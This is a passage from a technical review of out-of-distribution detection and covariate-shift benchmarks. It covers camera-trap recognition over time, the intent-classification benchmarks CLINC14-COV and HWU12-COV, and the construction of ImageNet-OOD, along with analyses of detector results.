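A camera's pictures also change while it stays in the same place. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 cameras from 17 datasets, each camera for at least six months. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of 30 days or more, trained on all the pictures up to the end of one period and tested on those from the next.

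To measure changes in the species mix, they add up the absolute changes in each species' share from one period to the next, then average these totals over all pairs of neighbouring periods. The result is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if every species is replaced each time. One of their example cameras scores 0.12. Another scores 0.77, which means that about 39% of the pictures in an average period would need a different label to match the previous period's mix. Vegetation, light and weather also change between periods, so comparing periods combines label shift and covariate shift, just as comparing locations does.

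Jeon and colleagues reduced the effect of species frequencies on the score by balancing the classes in each test set, setting aside species with fewer than ten pictures in a period, and averaging accuracy over classes. They left the training data unbalanced, so changes in species frequencies can still lower accuracy.

The starting model is BioCLIP 2, a version of CLIP for recognising living things. The table shows average scores for 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. The improved training method updates only a small part of the network and corrects for class imbalance.

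| Model | Average accuracy over classes (%) |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 75.8 |
| Ordinary training on all earlier periods | 53.2 |
| Improved training on all earlier periods | 82.2 |
| Improved training on data from all periods | 90.4 |

The last two rows differ by 8.2 points, which suggests that changes over time hurt performance substantially, although the model in the last row also had more training data. Time was not the only difficulty, because even with ordinary training on data from all periods, the model did worse than BioCLIP 2 with no further training at 214 of the 546 cameras. Jeon and colleagues attribute much of this to class imbalance, since the two most common classes make up about 71% of the pictures at an average camera.

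The two older benchmarks both draw their ID test pictures from days scattered among the training days, so their ID scores don't reflect most of the change that would occur at a working camera.

### Pictures on which better models do worse

A single OOD score can also hide opposite trends within the test set. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models and found that those with higher ID scores usually had higher OOD scores too. On iWildCam, a straight line explained 88% of the variation in rescaled OOD scores among models pretrained on ImageNet, and 54% among models trained from scratch. The trend was less regular with a different ID test set. Researchers have often taken such trends as a sign that harmful shortcuts, like relying on a familiar background, are uncommon.

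Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, challenged this reading with a method called OODSelect. One of their tests used four locations from the data of Beery and colleagues, three for training and one, with 6,122 pictures, for testing:

1. Train 2,980 varied models at the three known locations. Record each model's ID accuracy and which OOD pictures it classifies correctly.
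2. Using some of these models, search for a set of OOD pictures on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy.
3. Check the trend on the selected pictures with models that played no part in the search.

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 across all 6,122 pictures and −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. Both can be true. If a better model gains 5 points on 84% of the pictures and loses 10 points on the other 16%, its overall accuracy still rises by 2.6 points.

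The selected pictures differ from a set of the hardest ones. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead chose the pictures that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, and random selections kept the positive trend. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out included centred bobcats in daylight. A possible explanation is that the better models relied more on features that work only in daylight, but automated descriptions of the selected pictures were too inconsistent to confirm this.

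Checking the trend on separate models guards against a result that depends on the models used in the search. It does not show that the trend would appear in new pictures, and Salaudeen and colleagues did not test iWildCam. Anyone using such a subset as a covariate-shift test would also need to check its species frequencies, because selecting pictures by the models' mistakes can easily favour some species.

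## Matching classes across datasets: intent classification

Another way to make known classes look unfamiliar is to take their test examples from a different dataset. This suits intent classification, the task of working out what a user wants from a digital assistant, because researchers have published many datasets with overlapping classes. *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022) uses six of them to build two benchmarks, CLINC14-COV and HWU12-COV. Both test classifiers on known intents in unfamiliar wording and on requests that match no known intent.

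### One intent through every step

Khosla and Gangadharaiah read through the intents and queries by hand and found 16 clusters of intents with the same meaning. One cluster is about setting an alarm. It contains "alarm" from the CLINC dataset, "alarm_set" from both HWU64 and MASSIVE, and "alarm/set_alarm" from ROSTD. The other two datasets, SNIPS and BANKING, have no matching intent. For CLINC14-COV, the procedure is:

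1. Take 100 alarm queries from CLINC for training, 20 for validation and 30 for the ID test.
2. Draw 30 alarm queries at random from the other datasets for the shifted test set.
3. Do the same for the 13 other clusters that contain a CLINC intent. Each test set then has 420 known queries, with every intent equally common.
4. Add the same 1,000 out-of-scope queries to both test sets, to supply the unseen classes.

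A CLINC user might ask for "an alarm for 9 tomorrow", while one of the ROSTD queries is "wake me up after 2 hours".

The out-of-scope queries come from CLINC, the dataset introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). According to that paper, some were failed attempts to write a query for one of the dataset's 150 intents, and crowd workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on other topics. One query is about how the user's sports teams are doing.

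HWU12-COV reverses the direction. It uses the 12 clusters that contain an HWU64 or MASSIVE intent and treats those two datasets as a single source. The alarm intent has 341 training queries, 60 ID test queries, and 90 queries in the shifted set, which come from CLINC and ROSTD.

### Results with BERT

The main experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned on the known intents. The table gives macro F1 on those intents, averaged over ten runs, for three ways of rejecting out-of-scope queries. The softmax detector rejects a query when the classifier's highest probability is too low. The Mahalanobis detector rejects a query when the query's features are too far from the centre of every known intent, with distance measured relative to the spread of the training data. DCLOOS trains the classifier with synthetic out-of-scope queries as an extra class.

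| Detector | CLINC14-COV, ID | CLINC14-COV, shifted | HWU12-COV, ID | HWU12-COV, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.2 | 71.7 | 87.5 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.1 | 71.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| DCLOOS | 92.2 | 57.6 | 93.7 | 80.1 |
| Mahalanobis, 5 training queries per intent | 83.5 | 67.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

DCLOOS had the best ID score in both benchmarks and the worst shifted score. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model, made little difference to the Mahalanobis result on CLINC14-COV, which fell from 92.2 to 72.1 under shift.

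Overall accuracy understates the drop on known queries. The Mahalanobis detector's overall accuracy on CLINC14-COV fell from 95.2% to 86.9%, but 1,000 of the 1,420 queries are out-of-scope. Those queries are the same in both test sets, so the detector makes the same mistakes on them, and the extra errors must all be on the 420 known queries. The drop of 8.3 percentage points is about 118 queries, or 28% of the known ones. The same calculation for DCLOOS gives 42%.

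With only five training queries per intent, the gap on HWU12-COV nearly vanished because the ID score fell by 19 points while the shifted score fell by 11. On CLINC14-COV, a gap of 16.5 points remained. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that models trained on so little data may be more robust because they don't overfit, but these results are weak evidence of robustness.

### How a threshold turns new wording into errors

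One version of the Mahalanobis model got 2 of the 30 shifted queries with the "date" intent wrong when it had to choose among the 14 known intents. When it could also reject queries, it got 24 wrong.

Suppose CLINC's date queries are within 10 of the centre of the date intent, and out-of-scope queries are at least 14 from every centre. A distance threshold of 12 separates the two groups. A date query from another dataset might be 13 from the date centre and 25 from every other centre. Its nearest intent is still "date", so a classifier that must always choose an intent labels it correctly. But 13 is above the threshold, so the detector rejects it.

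The average scores suggest that this happened well beyond one intent. Rejecting known queries lowers F1 on the out-of-scope class, so that score and overall accuracy together bound how many known queries the detector rejected. For the Mahalanobis detector on CLINC14-COV, at least nine in ten errors on shifted known queries must have been rejections rather than confusions between intents.

The threshold was chosen using validation queries written in the same style as the training data, so it doesn't account for unfamiliar wording. In the example, raising it to 13.5 would fix the error without letting in any out-of-scope queries. A real detector may also have become worse at ranking known queries above out-of-scope ones, which no threshold could fix. F1 can't distinguish these two problems, but AUROC on the shifted test set would help, since it doesn't depend on a threshold.

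Detectors that respond less to style should lose fewer points. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* had described confidence-based detectors as missing changes in a text's background style. This is a weakness when flagging unfamiliar text, but an advantage when the classifier is supposed to answer reworded requests. On CLINC14-COV, the softmax detector lost 16.5 points, the least of the seven detectors tested, although it also had the lowest ID score.

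### Do matched intents mean the same thing?

A mismatch between the classes could also explain the date result, the jump from 2 errors to 24. The cluster matches a single HWU64 intent for date and time with two CLINC intents, "date" and "time". The class list for CLINC14-COV includes "date", with 100 training queries, but not "time", and Khosla and Gangadharaiah don't say whether they merged the two. If they trained only on date queries, a shifted query about the time belongs to an unseen class, and rejecting it is sensible even though it counts as an error. Without the option to reject, the model would probably still have answered "date", the closest of the 14 intents.

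The date intent supplies only 30 of the 420 known queries, so it can't explain most of the overall drop, but other intents may have similar problems. CLINC's "definition" queries ask what a word means, as in "define antebellum". The detector's errors on the shifted versions include "what is a mango" and "tell me about morel mushrooms". Khosla and Gangadharaiah attribute such errors to missing words like "define", but a CLINC annotator might have labeled these general-knowledge questions out-of-scope, which would make this concept shift. But "book a table at a fried chicken restaurant" is clearly a restaurant booking, so rejecting it is a real failure under covariate shift.

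If a classifier is trained on a narrow intent and tested on a broad one, the test set can include kinds of requests it never learned. Training on the broad intent and testing on the narrow one avoids this. In HWU12-COV, the classifier is trained on a combined date-and-time intent, which should cover the CLINC "date" and "time" queries used for testing. This may be one reason the drop is smaller on HWU12-COV.

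#### Ways to check a match

Larson and Leach (2022), in *Redwood*, studied overlapping intents in 13 datasets, including cases where one broad intent overlaps with several narrow ones. A BERT classifier trained on CLINC correctly classified every weather query in the CLINC test set. After they added HWU's weather intent as a separate class, accuracy on the same queries fell to 60%. This confusion is good evidence that the two weather intents largely match.

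They tested two ways to find matches automatically:

- **Classifier confusion:** Train a classifier on one dataset, run it on an intent from another, and check whether most of its answers fall in a single class.
- **Coverage:** For each query in one intent, find the most similar query in the other, and average these similarities.

In separate tests, the best version of the coverage method distinguished matching from non-matching pairs with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for classifier confusion. Coverage can also be measured in both directions, since a broad intent should cover a narrow one better than the reverse. But unfamiliar wording also lowers similarity, so someone still has to read the queries without a close match and decide whether the meaning has changed.

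Label definitions alone are not enough to match classes across datasets. In *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER*, Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen (2025) matched classes from four datasets in which annotators had marked names and terms in security reports. In several cases the published definitions suggested a good match, but annotators had applied the labels differently. For example, one dataset labelled the phrase "the malware" as malware, while another mostly reserved that label for named programs. A model trained on all four datasets scored lower on each than a model trained on that dataset alone.

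They also found a sentence that appeared in two datasets with different labels. This is the most direct evidence of concept shift, because the input is identical. Designers who match classes across datasets could search for such duplicates before building a split, although small datasets with little overlap may not contain any.

A designer can also avoid matching classes by collecting new queries for the existing intents. Larson, Zheng and colleagues did this in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity* by having crowd workers write queries without certain words. Banning "alarm" might produce "can you wake me up at noon", a query the Mahalanobis detector got wrong in CLINC14-COV. The intents keep their original definitions, but the designer has to pay for new queries and check that each one still fits its label.

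### Other changes in the two splits

Drawing the same number of test queries from each class avoids label shift only if the training classes are balanced too. They are in CLINC14-COV, but the HWU12-COV training set has 157 requests to repeat something and 794 requests to play music, so balancing the shifted set introduces a label shift. The Hellinger distance between the known-class proportions in the ID test set and those in the shifted set is 0.23.

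As on iWildCam, a class that makes up less of the test set tends to get a lower F1 score, but here the ID test has the rarer classes. It has 19 "repeat" queries, versus 90 in the shifted set. The gap in macro F1 on HWU12-COV may therefore understate the effect of the new wording. The difference in class balance may also help explain why the softmax detector, with five training queries per intent, scored higher on the shifted set (72.0) than on the ID test (69.1).

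The sources of the known and out-of-scope queries also differ:

| Test set | Training queries from | Known test queries from | Out-of-scope queries from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC14-COV, ID | CLINC | CLINC | CLINC |
| CLINC14-COV, shifted | CLINC | Other datasets | CLINC |
| HWU12-COV, ID | HWU64 and MASSIVE | HWU64 and MASSIVE | CLINC |
| HWU12-COV, shifted | HWU64 and MASSIVE | CLINC, ROSTD and SNIPS | CLINC |

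Only the first row tests unseen classes without a change of source, since all its queries come from one dataset. In the second, the out-of-scope queries resemble the training data in style and the known ones don't, so a detector that responds to style will tend to reject the known queries. In the third, style helps the same detector. It helps much less in the fourth, where seven of the 12 known intents contain only CLINC queries. Taking unseen intents from both the familiar and the unfamiliar sources would allow each shift to be measured separately.

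HWU12-COV may also contain wrong labels. CLINC's out-of-scope queries were checked against its own 150 intents, but none of those match HWU12-COV's intents for cancelling and listing alarms. If any out-of-scope query asks to cancel an alarm, the benchmark will count recognising it as an error.

The choice of unseen intents also affects how hard they are to detect. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, found that pretrained models did poorly on unsupported requests from the same domain as the supported ones. A detector trained on requests to set alarms, but not to cancel them, may reject a question about sports and still accept a request to cancel an alarm.

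Matching also removes most classes. CLINC14-COV keeps 14 of CLINC's 150 intents, and HWU12-COV keeps 12 of HWU64's 64. Most of the remaining intents are common requests, such as weather, music and alarms, so the results provide little evidence about specialised intents that only one dataset covers.

### Language models and newer tests

Newer language models can classify intents from a list of names in the prompt, without training examples. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tried this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 150 CLINC intents and tested the two shifts separately. Claude rejected 85.6% of out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. RoBERTa was more accurate on known intents (96.0% against 89.2%).

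To create covariate shift, they converted 120 queries to speech, added noise and transcribed the recordings automatically. At the highest noise level, Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. This is a purer test of covariate shift than CLINC14-COV because the same queries keep the same labels. But noise is only one kind of change, and the results don't show whether the noise made Claude reject more known queries. Tamang and colleagues warn that language models can cope with mild covariate shifts but fail abruptly on severe ones, such as highly specialised jargon.

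Prompting also changes what counts as an unseen class. When Rodrigues and Vas divided the intents between two imaginary apps, a RoBERTa model trained on the first app scored 0% on the second, because it could not output the new labels. Claude also had no training examples of the second app's intents, but it scored 93.9% when the prompt listed their names.

Nandy (2026), in *Known Intents, New Combinations*, avoided disagreements about labels by generating queries from templates that each belong to one intent by design. Each test request combined two known intents that never appeared together in training. A very small BERT model identified both in 91.5% of requests with familiar wording, but in only 11.0% when the individual intents also used new templates. This drop can't come from annotators drawing boundaries between intents differently. However, the generated queries are much less varied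 than real users' language.

*SCOPE* (2026) separates the two shifts in a test of which requests a language-model service should reject. One condition changes the boundary between supported and unsupported intents, another changes only the wording, and a control condition has no shift, to check for false signals. Other recent tests cover only one of the two shifts. *DROID* (2025), for example, treats 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents in a banking dataset as known and the rest as unseen.

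Benchmarks also differ on whether a detector should flag unfamiliar wording. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Meets Topology*, replaced words with synonyms, added typing errors and counted the altered texts as OOD. In CLINC14-COV, flagging a reworded alarm request is a mistake. A detector that is highly sensitive to wording could therefore do well on the first benchmark and badly on the second.

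Some designers match datasets for a whole task, which is easier than matching many separate intents. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS, a benchmark that pairs one training dataset for each task with three test datasets from other sources. For sentiment, the training data are Amazon reviews. BOSS's designers chose test datasets partly because a baseline model did much worse on them. This selects for difficult covariate shifts, but also for datasets whose annotators applied the labels differently, so a large drop in performance on BOSS could partly reflect concept shift.

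## ImageNet-OOD: unseen classes from the same image source

The source of unseen examples matters for photographs, as it did for the out-of-scope queries in the intent benchmarks. Researchers who test OOD detectors on images often train a classifier on ImageNet-1K, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and take the unseen classes from another dataset, such as iNaturalist (plants), SUN (scenes) or Textures (close-ups of surfaces). Each of these datasets has its own photographic style as well as its own classes. A detector that flags close-ups would do well on Textures even if it could not recognise a new class in an ordinary photograph.

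Other datasets can also contain the known classes by accident. To build NINCO, a hand-checked test set, researchers sampled 400 images from each of 11 popular test sets and removed every image that showed an ImageNet-1K object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 153 images from Places, a collection of scenes, passed this check. With a strong network and a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, the best detector accepted 25.3% of the full Places set as known classes but only 9.2% of the cleaned sample, so many of its apparent mistakes on the full set were probably correct answers.

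Yang and colleagues designed ImageNet-OOD to avoid both problems. They took the unseen classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K's classes come from. Both sets of images were collected the same way, which should keep differences in style small. The classes are also in WordNet, a database that links each noun to broader and narrower terms, so a designer can search for overlaps systematically.

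### From 21,000 classes to 637

The construction has four rules:

1. Remove the 1,000 training classes, along with their broader and narrower terms. "Frozen dessert" has to go because some frozen desserts are ice cream, which is a training class. "Pastry dough" has to go because it is a kind of dough, another training class. An earlier test set, ImageNet-O, had included it.
2. Remove all organisms. WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and doesn't always link them. It does not list "herbivore" as a broader term for "cattle", for instance, so the first rule would have missed it.
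3. Raise each training class to the most general level that still separates it from the others, and remove everything beneath it. If dogs were the only animals in training, "dog" would rise to "animal" and "cat" would go.
4. Check the remaining classes and images by hand. Violas and violins look almost identical unless they are side by side, so "viola" has to go.

After the first two rules, 5,074 candidates remained. Checking each against every training class would have taken about five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues instead compared training classes only with their "sister" classes, which have the same direct parent in WordNet. They compared microwaves, for example, with food processors, ice makers and other kitchen appliances. This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs.

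The manual selection of classes took 20 hours, or about five seconds per pair, with 50 random images of each class to look at. Yang and colleagues first picked 1,000 classes. According to their appendix, they applied the third rule only at this point. They then inspected the 1,000 images whose features were most similar to those of ImageNet-1K images. A final review for mislabelled images took six hours. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, about 50 per class.

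Comparing only sister classes assumes that classes in different branches of WordNet are easy to tell apart. "Aqualung" is a counterexample, because it is a piece of equipment but nearly all its pictures show scuba divers, a training class. The search for similar images found this one but may have missed others. The final list includes "beekeeper", although ImageNet-1K has a class for apiaries, where beekeepers work. It also includes "tank engine", a kind of steam locomotive, although steam locomotives are a training class.

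### When a cat is a new class

The third rule deals with the ambiguity described at the start, where a classifier trained only on "dog" and "vehicle" is given an image of a cat. Yang and colleagues find the common ancestor of every pair of training classes in WordNet and place each class one level below a common ancestor, so each class moves up the tree until one more step would merge it with another training class. The table applies this rule to a simplified tree in which "animal" is directly above "dog", "cow" and "cat".

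| Training classes | "Dog" rises to | A picture of a cat is |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, vehicle | Animal | An unfamiliar animal (covariate shift) |
| Dog, cow, vehicle | Dog | A new class |
| Animal, vehicle | – | An unfamiliar animal (covariate shift) |

Adding cows to the training data forces the classifier to distinguish between animals, so it can no longer treat everything with fur and legs as one class. ImageNet-OOD includes "food processor" for the same reason. ImageNet-1K has both toasters and microwaves, so a classifier trained on it cannot treat "microwave" as meaning any kitchen appliance. If microwaves had been the only kitchen appliance in the training data, the rule would have removed food processors.

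WordNet can't show which features a network has learned, but the rule fits the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, in which dogs were barely detectable as a new class. The training classes were aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so the rule would broaden "cat" to "animal" and exclude dogs.

Whether an image represents label shift or covariate shift depends on the classifier's labels as well as the image. ImageNet-OOD includes sitars, kotos and zithers, which are new classes for a classifier that has learned violins and cellos separately. For a classifier with a single "musical instrument" class, they would be unfamiliar members of a known class, and flagging them as out-of-distribution would be a mistake. Anyone who merges ImageNet-1K's labels into broader ones would have to reapply the rules for choosing classes before using the test set.

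### Gains that nearly vanish

Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Their baseline was the softmax detector from the intent experiments, based on the classifier's highest probability. The other eight use different signals:

- Max-Logit uses the highest raw score, or logit, before the classifier converts its scores to probabilities.
- Energy combines all the logits, by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.
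- Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and the classifier's weights for each class.
- ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of variation in the training data.
- ASH-B discards the weaker activations in the network's last hidden layer and sets the rest to a single value.
- ReAct caps unusually strong activations in that layer.
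- Mahalanobis is the distance-based detector from the intent experiments.
- KNN uses the distance to nearby training images.

The table gives AUROC times 100, averaged over the 13 networks. The first two columns use ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs as the known classes. OpenImage-O is a hand-selected test set from a different image collection. The last three columns compare ImageNet-OOD with known classes in an unfamiliar style: corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), renditions such as paintings and toys (ImageNet-R), and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch).

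| Detector | Photographs vs OpenImage-O | Photographs vs ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted vs ImageNet-OOD | Renditions vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
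| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

ASH-B beat the softmax baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but no detector beat the baseline by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues give the largest gain on ImageNet-OOD as 0.7 points, the figure for Max-Logit, but their results show a slightly larger gain for Max-Cosine.

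The ImageNet-OOD paper attributes the detectors' lost gains to image style. Among the images on which the detectors disagreed most, ViM tended to flag those that resembled textures, and ASH-B tended to flag those that resembled text. OpenImage-O appears to contain more images that look unlike ImageNet-1K photographs.

ImageNet-OOD's classes may also be closer in meaning to the training classes, which would make them harder to detect whatever their source. Later results support both explanations. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tested a new way of adjusting a network's activations. With a ResNet-50, the method beat Energy by 3.1 points on OpenImage-O and by 3.5 points on NINCO, which researchers usually count as close in meaning to ImageNet-1K. It did 0.8 points worse than Energy on the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark,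 which, like ImageNet-OOD, takes its classes from ImageNet-21K. This pattern fits the style explanation, but contamination in the Semantic Shift Benchmark could also be responsible, since only 208 of 400 images sampled from its hard part passed the NINCO team's check.

Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight models that match images to text, such as CLIP, thousands of extra words from WordNet. The words were chosen to be far in meaning from the 1,000 known classes, and images that matched them better than the known classes were flagged. At the usual threshold, the models wrongly accepted 1.2% of iNaturalist plant images, compared with 41.8% for a method without extra words. On ImageNet-OOD, the extra words made little difference (66.3% against 65.7%). The words mostly describe what is in a picture, not how it was photographed, so ImageNet-OOD is probably difficult at least partly because its classes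 are close in meaning to the known ones.

### Known classes in an unfamiliar style

In the last three columns of the table, 22 of the 27 scores are below 50. A score below 50 means the detector is more likely to flag a known class in an unfamiliar style than a new class in an ordinary photograph. The softmax baseline did best in all three columns, though never much better than chance.

When Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the softmax detector also rejected 18% of the ordinary photographs and 42% of the renditions that the classifier had labelled correctly. For ViM, the figures were 22% and 69%. A developer who tested only on ordinary photographs would have thought the two detectors fairly similar.

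Yang and colleagues tested whether renditions are easier to flag simply because they look less like the training images overall. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by their images' distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. At similar distances, Energy and ViM still detected renditions more easily than new classes, while the softmax results for the two datasets largely overlapped.

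Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident that it was an ostrich, but the photograph's ViM score fell from above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images to above only 62%. This is only one picture, but it suggests that a change in framing alone can greatly affect some detectors.

### Testing detectors on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so no image is in or out of distribution for it, and AUROC should be about 0.5 on every dataset. An AUROC far from 0.5 would mean the detector was responding to some general property of the images.

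The detectors scored around 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy photographs and renditions as familiar. Two other types of network showed mostly the same pattern, so the biases against blur and in favour of noise can't come entirely from training.

This test is also a useful purity check because it requires no trained classifier and no judgement about the classes. ImageNet-OOD passed, which suggests that it doesn't differ from ImageNet-1K in crude properties such as sharpness, but untrained networks could easily miss subtler differences in style. Yang and colleagues did not report this test for OpenImage-O, so we can't conclude from it that ImageNet-OOD is purer than OpenImage-O.

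### Should a detector find new classes or likely errors?

The low scores on sketches and renditions count against detectors only if known classes in an unfamiliar style should pass as familiar. Researchers disagree about this:

- **New-class detection:** A detector should flag only new classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues take this view, as mentioned earlier, because a good classifier should be able to handle known classes in any style. It suits developers who want to find new categories and collect data on them.
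- **Failure detection:** A detector should flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a classifier can never be right about a new class but may be right about a sketch of a known one, so the correct decision depends on the classifier.
- **Detecting any shift:** Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want detectors to flag covariate shifts too, because these can make a classifier's answers unreliable.

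| Aim | Sketch, classified correctly | Sketch, misclassified | Ordinary photograph, misclassified | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find new classes | Accept | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Find likely errors | Accept | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Find any shift | Flag | Flag | Accept | Flag |

Each aim requires a different test set. New-class detection needs unseen classes in a familiar style, ideally along with known classes in unfamiliar styles that the detector should accept. Failure detection needs a mixture of all the kinds of image in the table, and which images should be flagged depends on the classifier. If a better classifier recognises more sketches, fewer of them should be flagged. When the aim is to detect any shift, a difference in style between the known and unseen images is less of a flaw, because the detector should respond to style anyway. Even then, a test set with only one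 kind of shift helps to show which shift the detector has found.

#### The same detector under both aims

Max-Logit beat the softmax detector by 0.7 points at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD, but lost to it by 2.8 points (84.1 against 86.9) at finding errors on the same images. To find out why, Yang and colleagues separated the known-class images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong:

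| AUROC × 100 | Softmax | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified vs new classes | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Misclassified vs new classes | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| Correctly classified vs misclassified | 86.4 | 77.7 |

The overall AUROC for new classes is the average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy:

AUROC = accuracy × (AUROC on correct images) + (1 − accuracy) × (AUROC on misclassified images)

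At 76% accuracy, typical of ResNet-50, this gives 79.2 for softmax and 80.4 for Max-Logit. Correctly classified images lower Max-Logit's score by about 0.5 points relative to softmax and misclassified images raise it by 1.7, so all of its advantage comes from accepting images that the classifier got wrong.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cello a logit of 10 for "violin" and 9 for "cello", with all other classes far behind, and so mislabels it as a violin. Max-Logit scores the photograph as familiar because 10 is a high logit. The softmax detector is more likely to flag it because the two logits are close, which makes the highest probability only about 0.73. Since cello is a training class, a detector meant to find new classes should accept the photograph, but one meant to find errors should flag it.

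Failure-detection scores also depend on the mix of images a designer chooses. Based on the table, softmax would lead Max-Logit by only 0.6 points if all the errors came from new classes, but by 8.7 points if they all came from misclassified photographs of known classes. Averly and Chao avoid this problem by reporting each group separately. They found that no detector was best for every kind of error, and that the softmax baseline often did best on misclassified images of known classes. Their new classes came from other datasets, including Textures and SUN, so those results may partly reflect image style.

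The aims can also conflict in training. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. It improved detection of most new classes but considerably reduced accuracy on known classes under covariate shift.

### What the rules cost

Removing organisms was a simple way to avoid WordNet's inconsistencies, but it left ImageNet-OOD with no animals except nine classes of people, such as astronauts and nurses, which the rule appears to have missed. About four in ten ImageNet-1K classes are animals. The test set therefore can't show whether a detector would notice a new animal species, which users of a camera trap would want to know.

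The lack of animals could also inflate scores. Suppose a detector rated every animal photograph as more familiar than any ImageNet-OOD image, but did no better than chance on the other known-class images. If 40% of the known-class images showed animals, its AUROC would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, even though it couldn't tell a new object from a known one. Comparing ImageNet-OOD with only the non-animal training classes would remove this advantage.

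Another drawback is that ImageNet-OOD relies on manual judgement. A different team might classify some pairs as confusable rather than distinct, or the reverse, and five seconds per pair leaves little time for difficult cases. Some differences in style also remain. For example, the unseen classes include "map" and "Venn diagram", which a detector that flags text or diagrams would find without recognising a new kind of object.

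*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...* (2025) offers one alternative, which uses ImageNet-1K's own images and divides the 1,000 labels into known and unseen classes. Both groups then come from the same source, but an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier has already learned all 1,000 classes, so it would need retraining on only the known ones. CLIP and similar models don't need this retraining because a developer can leave the unseen classes off the list of names the model chooses from.

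Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for mislabelled photographs in ImageNet-1K's validation set. They started with 2,597 images that an earlier review had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 show new classes, found a known class in 962 and could not decide on the other 980. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that ImageNet-1K labels as an electric ray. About 58% of the 655 images show animals, which fills the largest gap in ImageNet-OOD. But every image was included because somebody mistook it for a known class, so the set is unusually difficult and can't represent new classes in general.

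### Scores in 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues also report recent results on ImageNet-OOD. They ran 21 detectors on each of eight networks and reported the best score on each test set. The table gives AUROC times 100 for six of the networks.

| Network | Earlier training | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 91.9 | 85.6 | 74.2 |
| DINOv3-7B | Unlabelled images | 97.9 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
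| DINOv2-g | Unlabelled images | 97.8 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 98.0 | 91.3 | 77.9 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 98.1 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| EVA02-L | ImageNet-21K and unlabelled images | 98.8 | 96.2 | 84.2 |

The bottom three networks were trained on labelled ImageNet-21K images before their final training on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-OOD's classes come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably already been trained on them. The highest score, EVA02-L's 96.2, is therefore weak evidence that it can detect classes it wasn't trained on. The two networks trained on unlabelled images also did clearly better than ResNet50, so labelled examples of the new classes can't explain the whole improvement. However, the large image collections used to train those two networks may have included similar pictures.

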